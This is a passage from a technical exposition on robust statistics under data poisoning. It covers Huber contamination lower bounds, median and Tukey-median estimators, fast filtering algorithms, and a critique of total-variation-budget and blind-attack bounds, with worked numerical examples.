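Here P_θ is the clean distribution and θ is the unknown quantity, such as the mean. The attacker may choose any distribution Q and may know θ when doing so. With η = 5%, about 50 observations in 1,000 come from Q, and the learner doesn't know which. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that this attacker can only add to the population, not remove from it.

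### The modulus of continuity

The two-point argument needs two truths that contamination can make look alike, and it gives the strongest limit for the pair that lies farthest apart. Chen, Gao and Ren (2017), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, measure how far apart such a pair can be with the modulus of continuity:

$$\omega(\eta)=\sup\Big\{\,d(\theta_1,\theta_2)\;:\;\mathrm{TV}(P_{\theta_1},P_{\theta_2})\le\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\Big\}$$

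This quantity is the greatest distance between any two parameters whose clean distributions lie within total variation distance η/(1 − η) of each other. Chen and colleagues trace the definition to a 1991 paper by David Donoho and Richard Liu and a 1994 paper by Donoho.

Their proof that contamination can make such a pair identical is short. Write t for η/(1 − η), and suppose that the two clean distributions, with densities p₁ and p₂, are exactly t apart. The area by which p₂ rises above p₁ is then t, and so is the area by which p₁ rises above p₂. If θ₁ is true, the attacker draws the false observations from the region where p₂ is higher, in proportion to the excess:

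$$q_1=\frac{\max(p_2-p_1,\,0)}{t}$$

Since η/t equals 1 − η, the contaminated density is

$$(1-\eta)\,p_1+\eta\,q_1=(1-\eta)\big[p_1+\max(p_2-p_1,0)\big]=(1-\eta)\max(p_1,p_2)$$

The last expression is symmetric in p₁ and p₂, so if θ₂ is true, the attacker can produce the same density by filling in the excess of p₁ over p₂. When the two distributions are closer than t, the attacker needs only part of the budget and can draw the rest of the observations from the true distribution.

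No attacker can do this for a pair farther apart than t. If the two mixtures agree, then (1 − η)(P₁ − P₂) = η(Q₂ − Q₁). The right-hand side is at most η for any event, so P₁ and P₂ differ by at most η/(1 − η). The coins with biases 0.45 and 0.55 are 0.10 apart, and solving η/(1 − η) = 0.10 gives η ≈ 9.1%, the fraction an attacker under malicious noise needed to make both look fair.

By the two-point argument, every learner has an expected error of at least ω(η)/2 for one truth in the worst pair. The attacker can also choose Q equal to the clean distribution, which leaves the learner with ordinary sampling error. Chen and colleagues combine the two facts into a general lower bound:

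$$\mathfrak{M}(\eta)\ \ge\ c\,\max\{\mathfrak{M}(0),\,\omega(\eta)\}$$

where 𝔐(0) is the minimax risk with clean data and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the sample size. They state it for a general loss. When the loss is squared distance, the modulus is a squared distance as well.

In *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, Chen and colleagues construct a learner that achieves the lower bound, up to constant factors, when the loss is the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions. The learner runs a tournament among candidate values of θ. For each pair of candidates, it finds the event to which they assign the most different probabilities. The winner is the candidate whose probability for that event is closer to the fraction of observations that fall in it. The candidate with the most wins becomes the estimate. A false observation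 changes each fraction by at most 1/n, however extreme its value. By contrast, the classical likelihood-ratio test multiplies together a factor for every observation, so a single false value can decide the outcome.

If two candidates are more than 2η apart in total variation distance, the two error probabilities of a match add up to at most

$$4\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{n}{2}\,(\mathrm{TV}-2\eta)^2\Big)$$

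With η = 5%, a distance of 0.2 and 2,000 observations, this is about 0.0002. Huber had already found the exactly optimal test for two candidates. It limits how much any one observation can count, and the tester has to know η to set the limits. The tournament doesn't require knowing η, but its guarantee holds only from a distance of 2η, or 0.10 in this example, while perfect forgery is already impossible above 0.053.

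### A bell curve with 5% contamination

Suppose that the clean measurements follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1. The curves of two such distributions with means Δ apart cross halfway between the means, and the event "above the midpoint" separates them best. Their total variation distance is

$$\mathrm{TV}=2\,\Phi(\Delta/2)-1$$

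where Φ(x) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. With η = 5%, the attacker can bridge a distance of 0.05/0.95, or 0.0526. Setting the formula equal to this value gives Φ(Δ/2) = 0.5263 and Δ = 0.132. Two means can therefore be 0.132 standard deviations apart and still produce the same contaminated data, so every learner has an expected error of at least 0.066 in one of the two cases. For small η, the floor is about 1.25η standard deviations.

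If adult heights have a standard deviation of 7 cm and 5% of the records are false, averages of 175.0 cm and 175.9 cm can be impossible to tell apart, so no analysis of the records can guarantee an error below about 0.46 cm.

The false heights in this attack fall mostly where genuine heights are common, so discarding outliers removes few of them. If the true average is the lower one, the attacker adds values above the midpoint, most often about one standard deviation above it. A filter that discards values more than three standard deviations from the midpoint would remove only about one false record in 90.

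The average of n clean measurements has a standard error of 1/√n, which falls to the floor of 0.066 at about 230 measurements. A survey with 5% false records therefore gains little from growing beyond a few hundred responses. Spending the budget on checking records would improve the estimate more, since halving η roughly halves the floor.

### Why the median works and the mean does not

The sample mean cannot guarantee any accuracy under contamination. If one height in 1,000 is recorded as 1,000,000 cm, the mean rises by about 1,000 cm. An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted data that can make its estimate arbitrarily bad. Blanchet and colleagues give it as 1/n for the mean of n values.

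The median reaches the Gaussian floor exactly when the sample is large. To push it up as far as possible, the attacker places all the false values far to the right. The median then settles at the point x with half of all the data below it, all of them genuine:

$$(1-\eta)\,\Phi(x)=\tfrac12$$

With η = 5%, this gives Φ(x) = 0.5263, the same equation as before, and x = 0.066. Moving the false values farther out doesn't change the result, because the median depends only on how many values fall on each side of it.

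Huber's own estimator is a compromise between the mean and the median. It minimizes a total penalty that grows with the square of the distance for measurements close to the estimate and linearly for those farther away. This limits how much any one measurement can influence the estimate. Blanchet and colleagues explain that Huber proved this estimator has the smallest worst-case variance in large samples when the contamination is symmetric around the true centre. Symmetric errors don't push the estimate in one direction, but an attacker would normally put all the false values on one side. Huber's proof therefore has little bearing on deliberate poisoning, though the limit on each measurement's influence also protects against it.

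### More dimensions

Many learners estimate a long list of averages at once, such as the mean of each of p measurements on every patient. Suppose that the measurements are independent Gaussians, each with a standard deviation of 1. Chen and colleagues prove that the minimax squared error is then, up to constant factors,

$$\max\Big\{\frac{p}{n},\ \eta^2\Big\}$$

The sampling term p/n grows with the dimension because the learner makes a separate error in each coordinate. The contamination term doesn't grow, because two such Gaussians differ only along the line that joins their means. Their total variation distance is still 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1, where Δ is now the Euclidean distance between the two mean vectors. At η = 5%, the modulus is therefore 0.132 whether each patient has one measurement or a thousand.

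Learners can easily do much worse than this. An obvious method is to take the median of each coordinate separately, but Chen and colleagues show that with p coordinates, its squared error can be p times too large. In their example, the attacker puts every false observation at the point (1, 1, …, 1). A value of 1 looks ordinary in each coordinate, but it lies above the centre and pushes the median up by 0.066. With 100 coordinates, the errors combine to a distance of 0.066 × √100, or 0.66, which is ten times the one-dimensional floor. The method still has a high breakdown point, so a high breakdown point doesn't guarantee accuracy at moderate levels of poisoning.

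Those false observations stand out along the diagonal, where each is 10 standard deviations from the centre. In 1975, John Tukey proposed a median that takes every direction into account. A plane through a candidate centre splits the data in two. The candidate's depth is the smallest share of observations that any such plane leaves on one side, and Tukey's median is the point with the greatest depth.

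A comparison with the true mean shows why this succeeds. In a large sample, each side of a plane through the true mean contains half of the genuine data, so the true mean has a depth of at least (1 − η)/2. Now take a candidate at distance r from the true mean, and cut at right angles to the line between them. The far side contains a share 1 − Φ(r) of the genuine data, plus at most all the false observations. Tukey's median is at least as deep as the true mean, so its distance r must satisfy

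$$(1-\eta)\big(1-\Phi(r)\big)+\eta\ \ge\ \frac{1-\eta}{2},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \Phi(r)\ \le\ \frac12+\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

At η = 5%, this gives r ≤ 0.132 in any number of dimensions, twice the lower bound of 0.066. The right-hand side reaches 1 when η is one third, and beyond that the argument gives no bound on the error. Chen and colleagues identify one third as the highest breakdown point of Tukey's median.

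With n observations of p measurements each, Tukey's median can tolerate on the order of √(np) false observations before its error exceeds the clean-data rate, while the coordinate-by-coordinate median can tolerate on the order of √n. For 10,000 observations of 100 measurements each, and ignoring constants, that is 1,000 false observations for Tukey's median and 100 for the coordinate-by-coordinate median.

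The floor can depend on what the learner is estimating. For the covariance matrix, which records how the measurements vary together, Chen and colleagues find a floor of the same order, η, for the error in the worst direction. Finding a principal component, the direction in which the data vary most, is harder if that direction barely stands out. In a model where the variance in that direction exceeds the variance in other directions by λ, the floor is of order η/λ, which is 0.1 when η = 5% and λ = 0.5.

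### When only the variance is bounded

The Gaussian floor relies on the learner knowing the shape of the clean distribution. Suppose the learner knows only that the distribution's standard deviation is at most σ. Insurance claims are an example, since most policies cost the insurer nothing in a given year and a few cost a great deal.

If η = 1%, then t = 1/99. In one portfolio, no policy produces a claim. In another, one policy in 99 produces a claim of €10,000, so the average cost per policy is €101 and the standard deviation is about €1,000. If the first portfolio is real, the attacker adds false claims of €10,000 until they make up 1% of the records; if the second is real, the attacker adds the same share of records without a claim. Either way, 1% of the records show a claim of €10,000, so the learner cannot determine whether the average cost is €0 or €101.

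In general, one distribution always gives 0, and the other gives a distant value a with probability t. The standard deviation of the second is a√(t(1 − t)), and setting this equal to σ fixes a. The difference between the means is then

$$t\,a=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{1-2\eta}}$$

For small η, this difference is close to σ√η. It shrinks more slowly than η because a rarer value can lie farther out without raising the standard deviation.

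A slightly different pair doubles the difference. Suppose a trader's daily result is zero on most days, but on one day in 99 the trader gains €10,000 in the first case and loses €10,000 in the second. The attacker makes the records identical by adding 1% false losses in the first case and 1% false gains in the second. The true means are €202 apart, so every learner has an error of at least €101, or about 0.10σ, in at least one case. No pair with the same σ can have means further apart, because each mean is at most σ√(t/(1 − t)) from the mean of the part that the two distributions share.

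The floors, in standard deviations, compare as follows:

| Poisoned fraction η | Gaussian clean data | Only the variance is bounded | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.00013 | 0.010 | 80 |
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.10 | 8 |
| 5% | 0.066 | 0.24 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.35 | 2.5 |

When the poisoned fraction η is 1%, the error floor is eight times higher without the Gaussian assumption. Sampling error falls to this higher floor after about 100 observations, compared with about 6,200 to reach the Gaussian floor. Cutting η from 1% to 0.01% lowers the Gaussian floor by a factor of 100 but the higher floor by only a factor of 10.

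A learner with unlimited computing time can come within a factor of two of the higher floor. It searches for any subset that contains a share 1 − η of the sample and has a standard deviation of at most σ. In a large sample the genuine observations form such a subset, so the search succeeds, although it may return a different one. The returned subset and the genuine data share at least 1 − 2η of the sample. Removing the observations outside this overlap moves either mean by at most σ√(η/(1 − 2η)), so the two means differ by at most twice that amount. The argument works because deleting a small share of either set barely moves its mean. Blanchet and colleagues note that Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues studied this property under the name "resilience".

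Heavy tails alone don't cause the higher floor. Chen and colleagues show that depth-based estimators retain their order-η error for a broad class of symmetric distributions, including the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no variance. In the trader's example, the error comes from asymmetry, because a rare gain with no matching loss moves the mean and the learner cannot rule it out in advance. The median wouldn't help, since it would be zero with or without the rare gain. The median reaches the Gaussian floor because a Gaussian's mean and median are equal. A hospital that wants the average cost of a patient, rather than the typical cost, can't assume that the two are equal.

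Assumptions between these two in strength give lower bounds on the error that also fall in between. Blanchet and colleagues report that if the clean data has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's but the shape of its distribution is otherwise unknown, the best possible error against an attacker with a total variation budget is of order η√ln(1/η).

In Liu and Gao (2018), in *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data*, the relevant assumption is smoothness. Their learner estimates the height of a probability density at one point, for example how common incomes of exactly €40,000 are. The attacker can hide or imitate a narrow bump there. If β measures the smoothness of the clean density, a bump of width h can be about h^β high, so its area is about h^(β+1). The attacker can pay for an area of about η, which gives a width of η^(1/(β+1)) and an error floor of order

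$$\eta^{\beta/(\beta+1)}$$

At η = 1%, and ignoring constants, this is 0.10 for β = 1 and 0.046 for β = 2, and it approaches 0.01 for very smooth densities. Liu and Gao find that when the learner knows only one of η and β, not knowing the other increases the error by at most a logarithmic factor. They also prove that when the learner knows neither, no estimator can achieve an error rate of this general kind for all values of η and β at once. A defender therefore can't always use the data in place of assumptions about η and β.

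### Fast estimators

Tukey's median is hard to use in high dimensions. Blanchet and colleagues note that computing it is NP-hard, so computer scientists believe no fast exact method exists. Chen and colleagues recommend using their own depth-based covariance estimator only for up to about ten dimensions.

For decades the fast alternatives were much less accurate. According to *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016), until shortly before that paper, every known polynomial-time estimator of a Gaussian mean had an error of order η√p. With p = 10,000 dimensions, that is 100 times the order of the floor. In separate 2016 papers, Lai, Rao and Vempala reduced the factor √p to √ln p, and a group that included Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart reached an error of order η√ln(1/η), which doesn't depend on the dimension.

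One of that group's algorithms, a filter, relies on the fact that false data cannot move the mean far without increasing the variance. To move the mean by δ in some direction, a share η of the data must lie about δ/η away on average, which adds about δ²/η to the variance in that direction. The algorithm finds the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance there is close to 1, as it should be, the ordinary mean is accurate enough. Otherwise the algorithm removes observations that lie far out in that direction and starts again. With 5% of the data at the point (1, 1, …, 1) in 100 dimensions, the variance along the diagonal is about 5.7 instead of 1, so the filter quickly detects the attack that made the coordinate-by-coordinate median fail.

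The remaining factor of √ln(1/η) comes from the tails. An attacker who can also delete genuine data can cut off part of a tail, which lowers the variance by up to order η ln(1/η). The attacker can then add false data that raises the variance by the same amount, so the total does not look unusual. Setting δ²/η equal to η ln(1/η) gives a shift of δ = η√ln(1/η) that the filter cannot detect.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart give strong evidence that no fast algorithm can remove this factor when the attacker may choose any distribution within total variation distance η of the true one. They study statistical-query algorithms, which use averages of bounded functions of the data, each known up to a small error, rather than individual observations. Many standard methods, including spectral methods, methods of moments and local search, work this way or can be made to. For this class, they prove that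 an error of order η√ln(1/η) is essentially the best possible in polynomial time.

The proof uses distributions that match a Gaussian on many moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on), so simple averages look normal. To detect the attack, an algorithm would have to find a direction in which the data aren't Gaussian. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) compares this kind of search to looking for a needle in an exponentially large haystack.

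The bound from Diakonikolas and colleagues concerns running time, and they describe a slower statistical-query algorithm that reaches the optimal order η in a time close to that bound. The result does not rule out a better fast algorithm outside the class, but they note that every algorithm then known to have a useful guarantee for these problems either belonged to the class or had a version that did. For an ordinary average, the possible gain in accuracy is small. The factor √ln(1/η) is about 1.7 at η = 5% and 2.1 at η = 1%, which matters less than the choice between the two assumptions in the table.

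In Huber's model, where the attacker cannot delete anything, fast algorithms can estimate a Gaussian mean with error of the optimal order. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) credits *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* with a polynomial-time algorithm whose error is of order η. It examines whether an algorithm can match this error in a running time almost proportional to the size of the data, where earlier methods had an error larger by a factor of √ln(1/η). Whether an attacker can delete data therefore affects both the floor and how accurate a fast estimator can be.

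Contamination hampers fast methods more when the mean is sparse, meaning that only k of its p coordinates are nonzero. With clean data, a fast method can estimate such a mean to a fixed accuracy from about k ln p observations by averaging each coordinate and setting small averages to zero. Contamination doesn't change the number of observations that a learner with unlimited time needs, up to constants, but the fast robust methods known in 2016 and 2017 used about k² ln p. For 10,000 coordinates of which 20 are nonzero, and ignoring constants, that is about 3,700 observations instead of 180. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that statistical-query algorithms cannot avoid this quadratic gap. They find a similar gap for covariance matrices, where the required sample grows from order p to order p².

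*Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the sparse problem with error of order η, without the extra factor √ln(1/η). The algorithm needs about k²/η² observations, up to logarithmic factors. For k = 20 relevant coordinates and η = 5%, k²/η² is 160,000, compared with 8,000 for k/η². A defender with a few thousand records may therefore have enough information to limit the damage but no known fast method to extract it.

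## Attackers known only by their budget, and attackers who know nothing

The attackers so far add, overwrite or replace a share of the records. Someone who tampers with a sensor might instead change every reading a little. The total variation budget of Xu and colleagues covers such cases because it limits only the effect of an attack. Under this budget, the data may come from any distribution Q within total variation distance β of the clean distribution P.

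Suppose the readings follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the tampering adds 0.1 to each. Every reading is false, but the total variation distance between the original and altered distributions is only about 0.04, so a budget of β = 4% covers the attack. An attacker who replaced 4% of the readings with carefully chosen values could produce the same distribution.

### Le Cam's lemma with a budget

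Xu and colleagues start from a standard form of Le Cam's lemma for clean data. If a sample of n observations comes from either P₁ or P₂, with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, every learner has a worst-case risk of at least

$$\frac{d(\theta_1,\theta_2)}{4}\int \min\big(p_1^n(S),\,p_2^n(S)\big)\,dS$$

Here p₁ⁿ(S) is the probability density of the whole sample S under the first truth. The integral is the overlap between the two distributions of samples, which equals 1 − TV(P₁ⁿ, P₂ⁿ). Choosing two truths that are far apart makes the distance in the bound large, but their overlap soon vanishes as n grows. The lemma therefore gives the best bound for a pair that n observations can barely separate, and these pairs get closer together as n grows.

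The first theorem of Xu and colleagues puts poisoned distributions in place of the clean ones inside the integral:

$$\frac{d(\theta_1,\theta_2)}{4}\ \sup_{Q_1,Q_2}\int \min\big(q_1^n(S),\,q_2^n(S)\big)\,dS$$

As stated, the theorem takes Q₁ and Q₂ from a single family, whichever truth holds. This allows an attacker to send data that has nothing to do with the truth. The second theorem adds the budget, so that Q₁ must lie within β of P₁ and Q₂ within β of P₂. The lower bound becomes

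$$\frac{d(\theta_1,\theta_2)}{4}\left(\int \min\big(p_1^n(S),\,p_2^n(S)\big)\,dS+\delta\right)$$

The integral is the clean term from Le Cam's lemma, and δ is the adversarial term. (In this section, δ is not the probability of failure that it was earlier.)

The proof again counts the learner's estimate as a vote for the nearer truth. On clean data, the probability of a wrong vote under P₁ and the probability of a wrong vote under P₂ add up to at least the overlap. The attacker can raise the first probability by some amount δ₁ and the second by δ₂, and δ is their sum. Neither increase can exceed the total variation distance between the clean and poisoned samples, so

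$$0\ \le\ \delta\ \le\ \sup_{Q_1}\mathrm{TV}(P_1^n,Q_1^n)+\sup_{Q_2}\mathrm{TV}(P_2^n,Q_2^n)$$

Xu and colleagues see the split as the main advantage of their theorem, because statisticians have already worked out Le Cam bounds for many problems and only δ would be left to analyse. The theorem also covers an attacker who uses a different distribution for each observation.

### Means, classifiers and rotations

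To apply the theorem to the mean of a Gaussian, Xu and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(p₁/p₂) over draws from P₁. It measures how much evidence one observation gives, on average, that it came from P₁ and not P₂. The evidence from independent observations adds up, so n observations have n times the divergence of one. Two distributions with divergence D overlap by at least ½e^(−D). If λ is the smallest variance of the data in any direction, and the two means lie a distance u apart, the bound on the risk is

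$$\frac{u}{8}\left(e^{-nu^2/(2\lambda)}+2\delta\right)$$

Xu and colleagues set u = √(λ/n), which makes the first term as large as possible. They treat two other problems in a similar way:

| Problem | What the learner estimates | Loss | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean estimation | The centre of a Gaussian | Distance | √λ/(8√n) · (1/√e + 2δ) |
| Binary classification | A vector w; positive examples centre on w and negative ones on −w | Squared distance | λ/(8n) · (1/√e + 2δ) |
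| Procrustes analysis | The rotation or reflection that carries one set of points onto another | Squared distance | s²/(8nσ²) · (1/e + 2δ) |

Procrustes analysis compares shapes, for example by rotating one scan of a bone until it lines up with another. In the last row, σ² is the variance of the points and s² is the variance of the measurement noise. The proof relies on the triangle inequality, which squared distance does not satisfy. Fixing the proof halves the constants in the last two rows but does not change the rates.

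Xu and colleagues then bound δ for two ways of adding noise to every observation. The first is Gaussian noise whose mean has length at most c and whose spread may be anything from zero up to a limit set by that mean. It moves the distribution of the whole sample by at most c√n/(2√λ). The second is uniform noise between −c and c. For one-dimensional data with unit variance, the corresponding limit is

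$$\sqrt{\frac{cn}{\sqrt{2\pi}}+\frac{nc^2}{4}}$$

With c = 0.1 and n = 10,000, these limits are 5 and about 21, both above 1, the largest possible total variation distance. Xu and colleagues deal with this by making c smaller as n grows. To keep the limits at 0.01 for 10,000 observations, c has to be 0.0002 for Gaussian noise and about 0.000000025 for uniform noise. Few defenders can expect an attacker to weaken as they collect more data, since a tampered sensor that adds 0.1 to each reading does so however many readings they collect.

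### Why these bounds shrink to zero

The example of the sensor shows how much the formula for the mean misses. Take 10,000 readings with unit variance, and let the attacker shift all of them by up to 0.1, which is Gaussian noise with zero spread. Since δ is the sum of two differences between probabilities, it cannot exceed 2. The bound in the table is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{8\times100}\,(0.61+4)\approx0.006$$

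Suppose the true mean is either −0.1 or 0.1. The attacker shifts the readings up in the first case and down in the second, so both data sets follow a bell curve centred on 0. By the two-point argument, every learner has an expected error of at least 0.1 in one of the two cases, which is about 17 times the formula's largest possible value. With a million readings, this lower bound is still 0.1, but the formula's largest possible value falls to 0.0006.

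One cause is that the theorem gives only an upper bound on δ. A lower bound on risk needs a lower bound on each of its terms, and the one for δ is zero. The proof also defines δ through a particular learner's votes, so δ varies between learners. If a learner ignores the data and always answers −0.1, no attack can change its vote, so δ = 0. The formula then guarantees only the clean term for this learner, even though its error is 0.2 whenever the true mean is 0.1. The theorem therefore guarantees no more than the clean term across all learners.

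Xu and colleagues also remark that δ is at most 2β. This holds for a single observation, but whole samples can differ far more than single observations do. In the example, the distance between a shifted reading and a clean one is 0.04. Over 10,000 readings, the shift moves the average by ten standard errors, so the distance between the clean and shifted samples is almost 1. If a learner reliably separates the two clean cases, its probabilities of a wrong vote add up to almost 0 before the attack and to 1 after it. δ is therefore close to 1, whereas the remark would put it at 0.08 or less. The three applications contain the same error, since they bound δ using distances between single observations, while the theorem uses distances between samples.

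The choice of the pair weakens the bound most. Xu and colleagues set u = √(λ/n), which picks the two truths as if there were no attacker. In the example these truths are 0.01 apart, although the attacker can bridge a distance of 0.2. Xu and colleagues note that the bound tends to zero if δ grows more slowly than √n, which always happens because δ never exceeds 2. Keeping δ in the maximization as a constant would not help, because pairs farther apart would then give ever larger bounds. But δ also depends on the pair, and for a good learner it falls towards zero once the two truths are too far apart for the attacker to bridge.

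### A lasting floor from the first theorem

The proof of the first theorem also gives a better bound. Its steps remain valid when Q₁ must be a permitted attack on P₁ and Q₂ on P₂. If one distribution Q is permitted for both, the attacker can choose Q₁ = Q₂ = Q. The overlap is then 1 for every sample size, and the bound is d(θ₁, θ₂)/4, or 0.05 in the example. The direct form of the two-point argument doubles this to 0.1.

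Such a Q exists whenever P₁ and P₂ are at most 2β apart. The attacker can mix them in equal parts, which gives

$$\mathrm{TV}\Big(P_1,\ \tfrac12P_1+\tfrac12P_2\Big)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2)\le\beta$$

and the same holds for P₂. If P₁ and P₂ are more than 2β apart, no distribution lies within β of both. Every learner therefore has a worst-case risk of at least

$$\frac12\,\sup\Big\{\,d(\theta_1,\theta_2)\;:\;\mathrm{TV}(P_{\theta_1},P_{\theta_2})\le2\beta\Big\}$$

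which is half the modulus of continuity, with 2β in place of Huber's η/(1 − η). The reach is nearly twice as long because this attacker can thin out observations in one region as well as add them in another.

For a Gaussian with unit variance and β = 5%, the attacker can make two means 0.251 apart look alike, so the floor is half that distance, 0.126, compared with 0.066 under Huber contamination. For heights with a standard deviation of 7 cm, that is about 0.9 cm instead of 0.46 cm. The median again matches the floor in large samples. The attacker can change the share of observations below any given value by at most five percentage points, so the median can move no further than the point where the clean cumulative curve reaches 55%, 0.126 standard deviations from the centre.

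In the classification problem, the error in estimating the vector w has the same floor, but its effect on predictions depends on w. With one feature, the best classifier uses only the sign of w, so a learner who cannot tell whether w is 1 or 1.2 makes the same predictions either way. If w is either −0.1 or 0.1, an attacker with a budget of 4% can make the feature look unrelated to the label. The best classifier for either value has an error of 46%, and guessing the wrong sign raises it to 54%. The loss in the table does not distinguish these two situations because it measures the distance to w.

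Procrustes analysis in the plane shows how large the gap to the published formula can be. If the measurement noise is a tenth of the spread of the points, an attacker with β = 5% can hide a rotation of about 1.15°, which leaves every learner with a worst-case error of at least 0.57°. In the table's squared loss, this lower bound is about 0.0002, whereas the formula gives at most 0.00000055 at 10,000 points.

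Xu and colleagues advise assuming a small β because a large one would make the poisoning easy to detect, but that depends on which Q the attacker chooses. Shifting a bell curve by one standard deviation moves it a total variation distance of 0.38, and the result is still a bell curve. Someone who doesn't already know the mean and has no trusted readings for comparison would see nothing wrong with it.

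### Attackers who cannot see the truth

To mislead the learner about the sensor, the attacker had to know whether to push the readings up or down. Beatson, Wang and Liu (2016), in *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners*, study an attacker who knows only the family of distributions that the true one belongs to, and sees neither the training data nor the learner's algorithm. This blind attacker injects records from a distribution G, so the data follow a Huber mixture in which a share η comes from G.

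Beatson and colleagues consider privacy as well as attacks on spam filters and intrusion detectors. A person might send an online service made-up data along with genuine data so that the service cannot work out their income or medical history. The user is then the "attacker", and the company is the learner.

How much harm such an attacker can do depends on what the learner knows. An informed learner knows both η and G. For example, a company could learn G by reading the published code of a browser extension that generates fake searches. A blind learner knows η and a family of distributions that contains G, but not G itself.

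An informed learner can subtract the known effect of the fake records. Suppose that a share θ of genuine answers to a question are "yes", and that a share η of all answers are the tosses of a fair coin. The overall share of "yes" is r = (1 − η)θ + η/2, so the learner can estimate

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat r-\eta/2}{1-\eta}$$

where r̂ is the share of "yes" in the data. With 10,000 answers, η = 20% and θ near one half, the standard error is 0.00625. It would be 0.005 if all the answers were genuine, and 0.0056 if the learner could pick out the 8,000 genuine ones. The fake answers reduce the effective sample to n(1 − η)², or 6,400, because the learner does not know which ones to discard. The error still falls to zero as the number of answers grows.

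The fake answers do protect individuals. When coin tosses replace 20% of the answers, a recorded "yes" is nine times as likely if the genuine answer is "yes" as if it is "no", so it doesn't prove that the genuine answer was "yes". Beatson and colleagues relate their setting to local differential privacy, which limits this ratio for every possible record. They adapt their proofs from work on local differential privacy by Duchi, Wainwright and Jordan.

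### How fake records hide rare events

Known fakes do more harm when the learner is looking for something rare. Suppose a network log has ten types of message, and a defender wants to know whether one type, an alarm, ever occurs in genuine traffic. If 1% of genuine messages are alarms, 300 clean records have a 95% chance of containing at least one, and one is enough to answer the question. Now suppose 10% of the records are fakes, spread evenly over the ten types. Alarms then make up 1% of the log even if none are genuine, and 1.9% if 1% of genuine messages are alarms. Even a learner who knows exactly how the fakes arise needs about 2,800 records to tell these rates apart.

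If only 0.1% of genuine messages are alarms, the defender needs about 3,000 records if the data is clean and about 200,000 if it is poisoned. Making alarms ten times rarer multiplies the clean requirement by ten and the poisoned requirement by more than seventy. Another tenfold drop multiplies the poisoned requirement by close to a hundred.

In terms of KL divergence, an alarm in the clean log is decisive evidence, because it is impossible under one of the hypotheses. In the poisoned log, every type of message is possible under both, so no single record can prove much. If the data take K possible values and the fakes are spread evenly over them, each value has a probability of at least η/K. The gap between the two poisoned distributions is 1 − η times the gap between the clean ones. Together these facts give

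$$D(P_1\|P_2)+D(P_2\|P_1)\ \le\ \frac{2K(1-\eta)^2}{\eta}\,\mathrm{TV}(F_1,F_2)^2$$

where F₁ and F₂ are the clean distributions, P₁ and P₂ the poisoned ones, and D the KL divergence. Because the distance enters as a square, hypotheses that were already close become much harder to separate.

Beatson and colleagues use such limits on divergence to derive lower bounds on risk. For two hypotheses, they use Le Cam's method, which shows that the risk stays high as long as n times the divergence is small. For many hypotheses, they use Fano's method, which compares the information in the records with the information needed to pick out the right hypothesis. Picking out one of 1,024 candidates takes 10 bits. If each record provides at most 0.001 bits, 4,000 records provide at most 4, and by Fano's inequality every learner picks the wrong candidate with probability at least 1 − (4 + 1)/10, or 50%.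 If the fakes halve the information in each record, the same limit applies to 8,000 records.

For continuous measurements, Beatson and colleagues state the inequality with the volume of the range of possible values in place of 2K. That version cannot hold in general, because switching from centimetres to metres divides the volume of a one-dimensional range by 100 but changes neither the divergence nor the total variation distance. Evenly spread fakes hide little when the genuine values cluster in a narrow part of the range, because the fakes rarely fall there.

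This affects their result for estimating a mean. For distributions whose mean square is at most 1, they give the informed learner a squared error of order

$$\frac{1}{1-\eta}\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{n}}$$

which falls much more slowly than the clean rate of 1/n. At 10,000 observations, leaving out constants and the dependence on η, the slow rate gives 0.01 and the clean rate 0.0001. But if all values lie in a fixed range, the learner can take the ordinary average, subtract the known contribution of the fakes and divide by 1 − η, which brings the squared error back to order 1/n. The slow rate can arise when the attacker may place the fakes at more and more extreme values as n grows. Genuine extreme values are then as hard to detect as the alarms in the log, and each has a large effect on the mean.

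Their bound for linear regression has the ordinary rate. With d coefficients, noise of at most σ, and input variables that are uncorrelated and equally scaled, evenly spread fakes give an informed learner a squared error of at least order

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}\cdot\frac{\eta}{(1-\eta)^2}$$

compared with σ²d/n on clean data. At η = 60%, this corresponds to an effective sample of 0.27n, fewer than the 0.4n genuine observations. Doubling the data still halves the bound. At η = 10%, the effective sample would be 8.1n, more data than the learner has, so the formula adds nothing to the clean bound. It improves on a simple count of the genuine observations only when more than half of the data is fake. The factor that depends on η also rests on the inequality with the volume, which makes it less reliable than the dependence on n.

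### Learners who do not know the fakes

A blind learner does not know what the attacker contributed, so it cannot subtract it. In the survey with 20% fake answers, the attacker might send only "yes" or only "no". If half of all recorded answers are "yes", the genuine "yes" share could be 62.5% (if every fake answer is "no") or 37.5% (if every fake answer is "yes"). The data are the same in both cases, so any blind learner has an expected error of at least 12.5 percentage points in one of them, however many answers it collects. By comparison, the informed learner's standard error was 0.6 points with 10,000 answers.

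Beatson and colleagues show that once half of the data is fake, the fakes can make any two hypotheses, F₁ and F₂, indistinguishable to the learner. At exactly half, the fakes follow F₂ when F₁ is true and F₁ when F₂ is true, so the learner always sees an equal mixture of the two. At 60%, two thirds of the fakes follow the false hypothesis and the rest follow some fixed distribution. The learner may be able to recover both F₁ and F₂ but cannot tell which is genuine.

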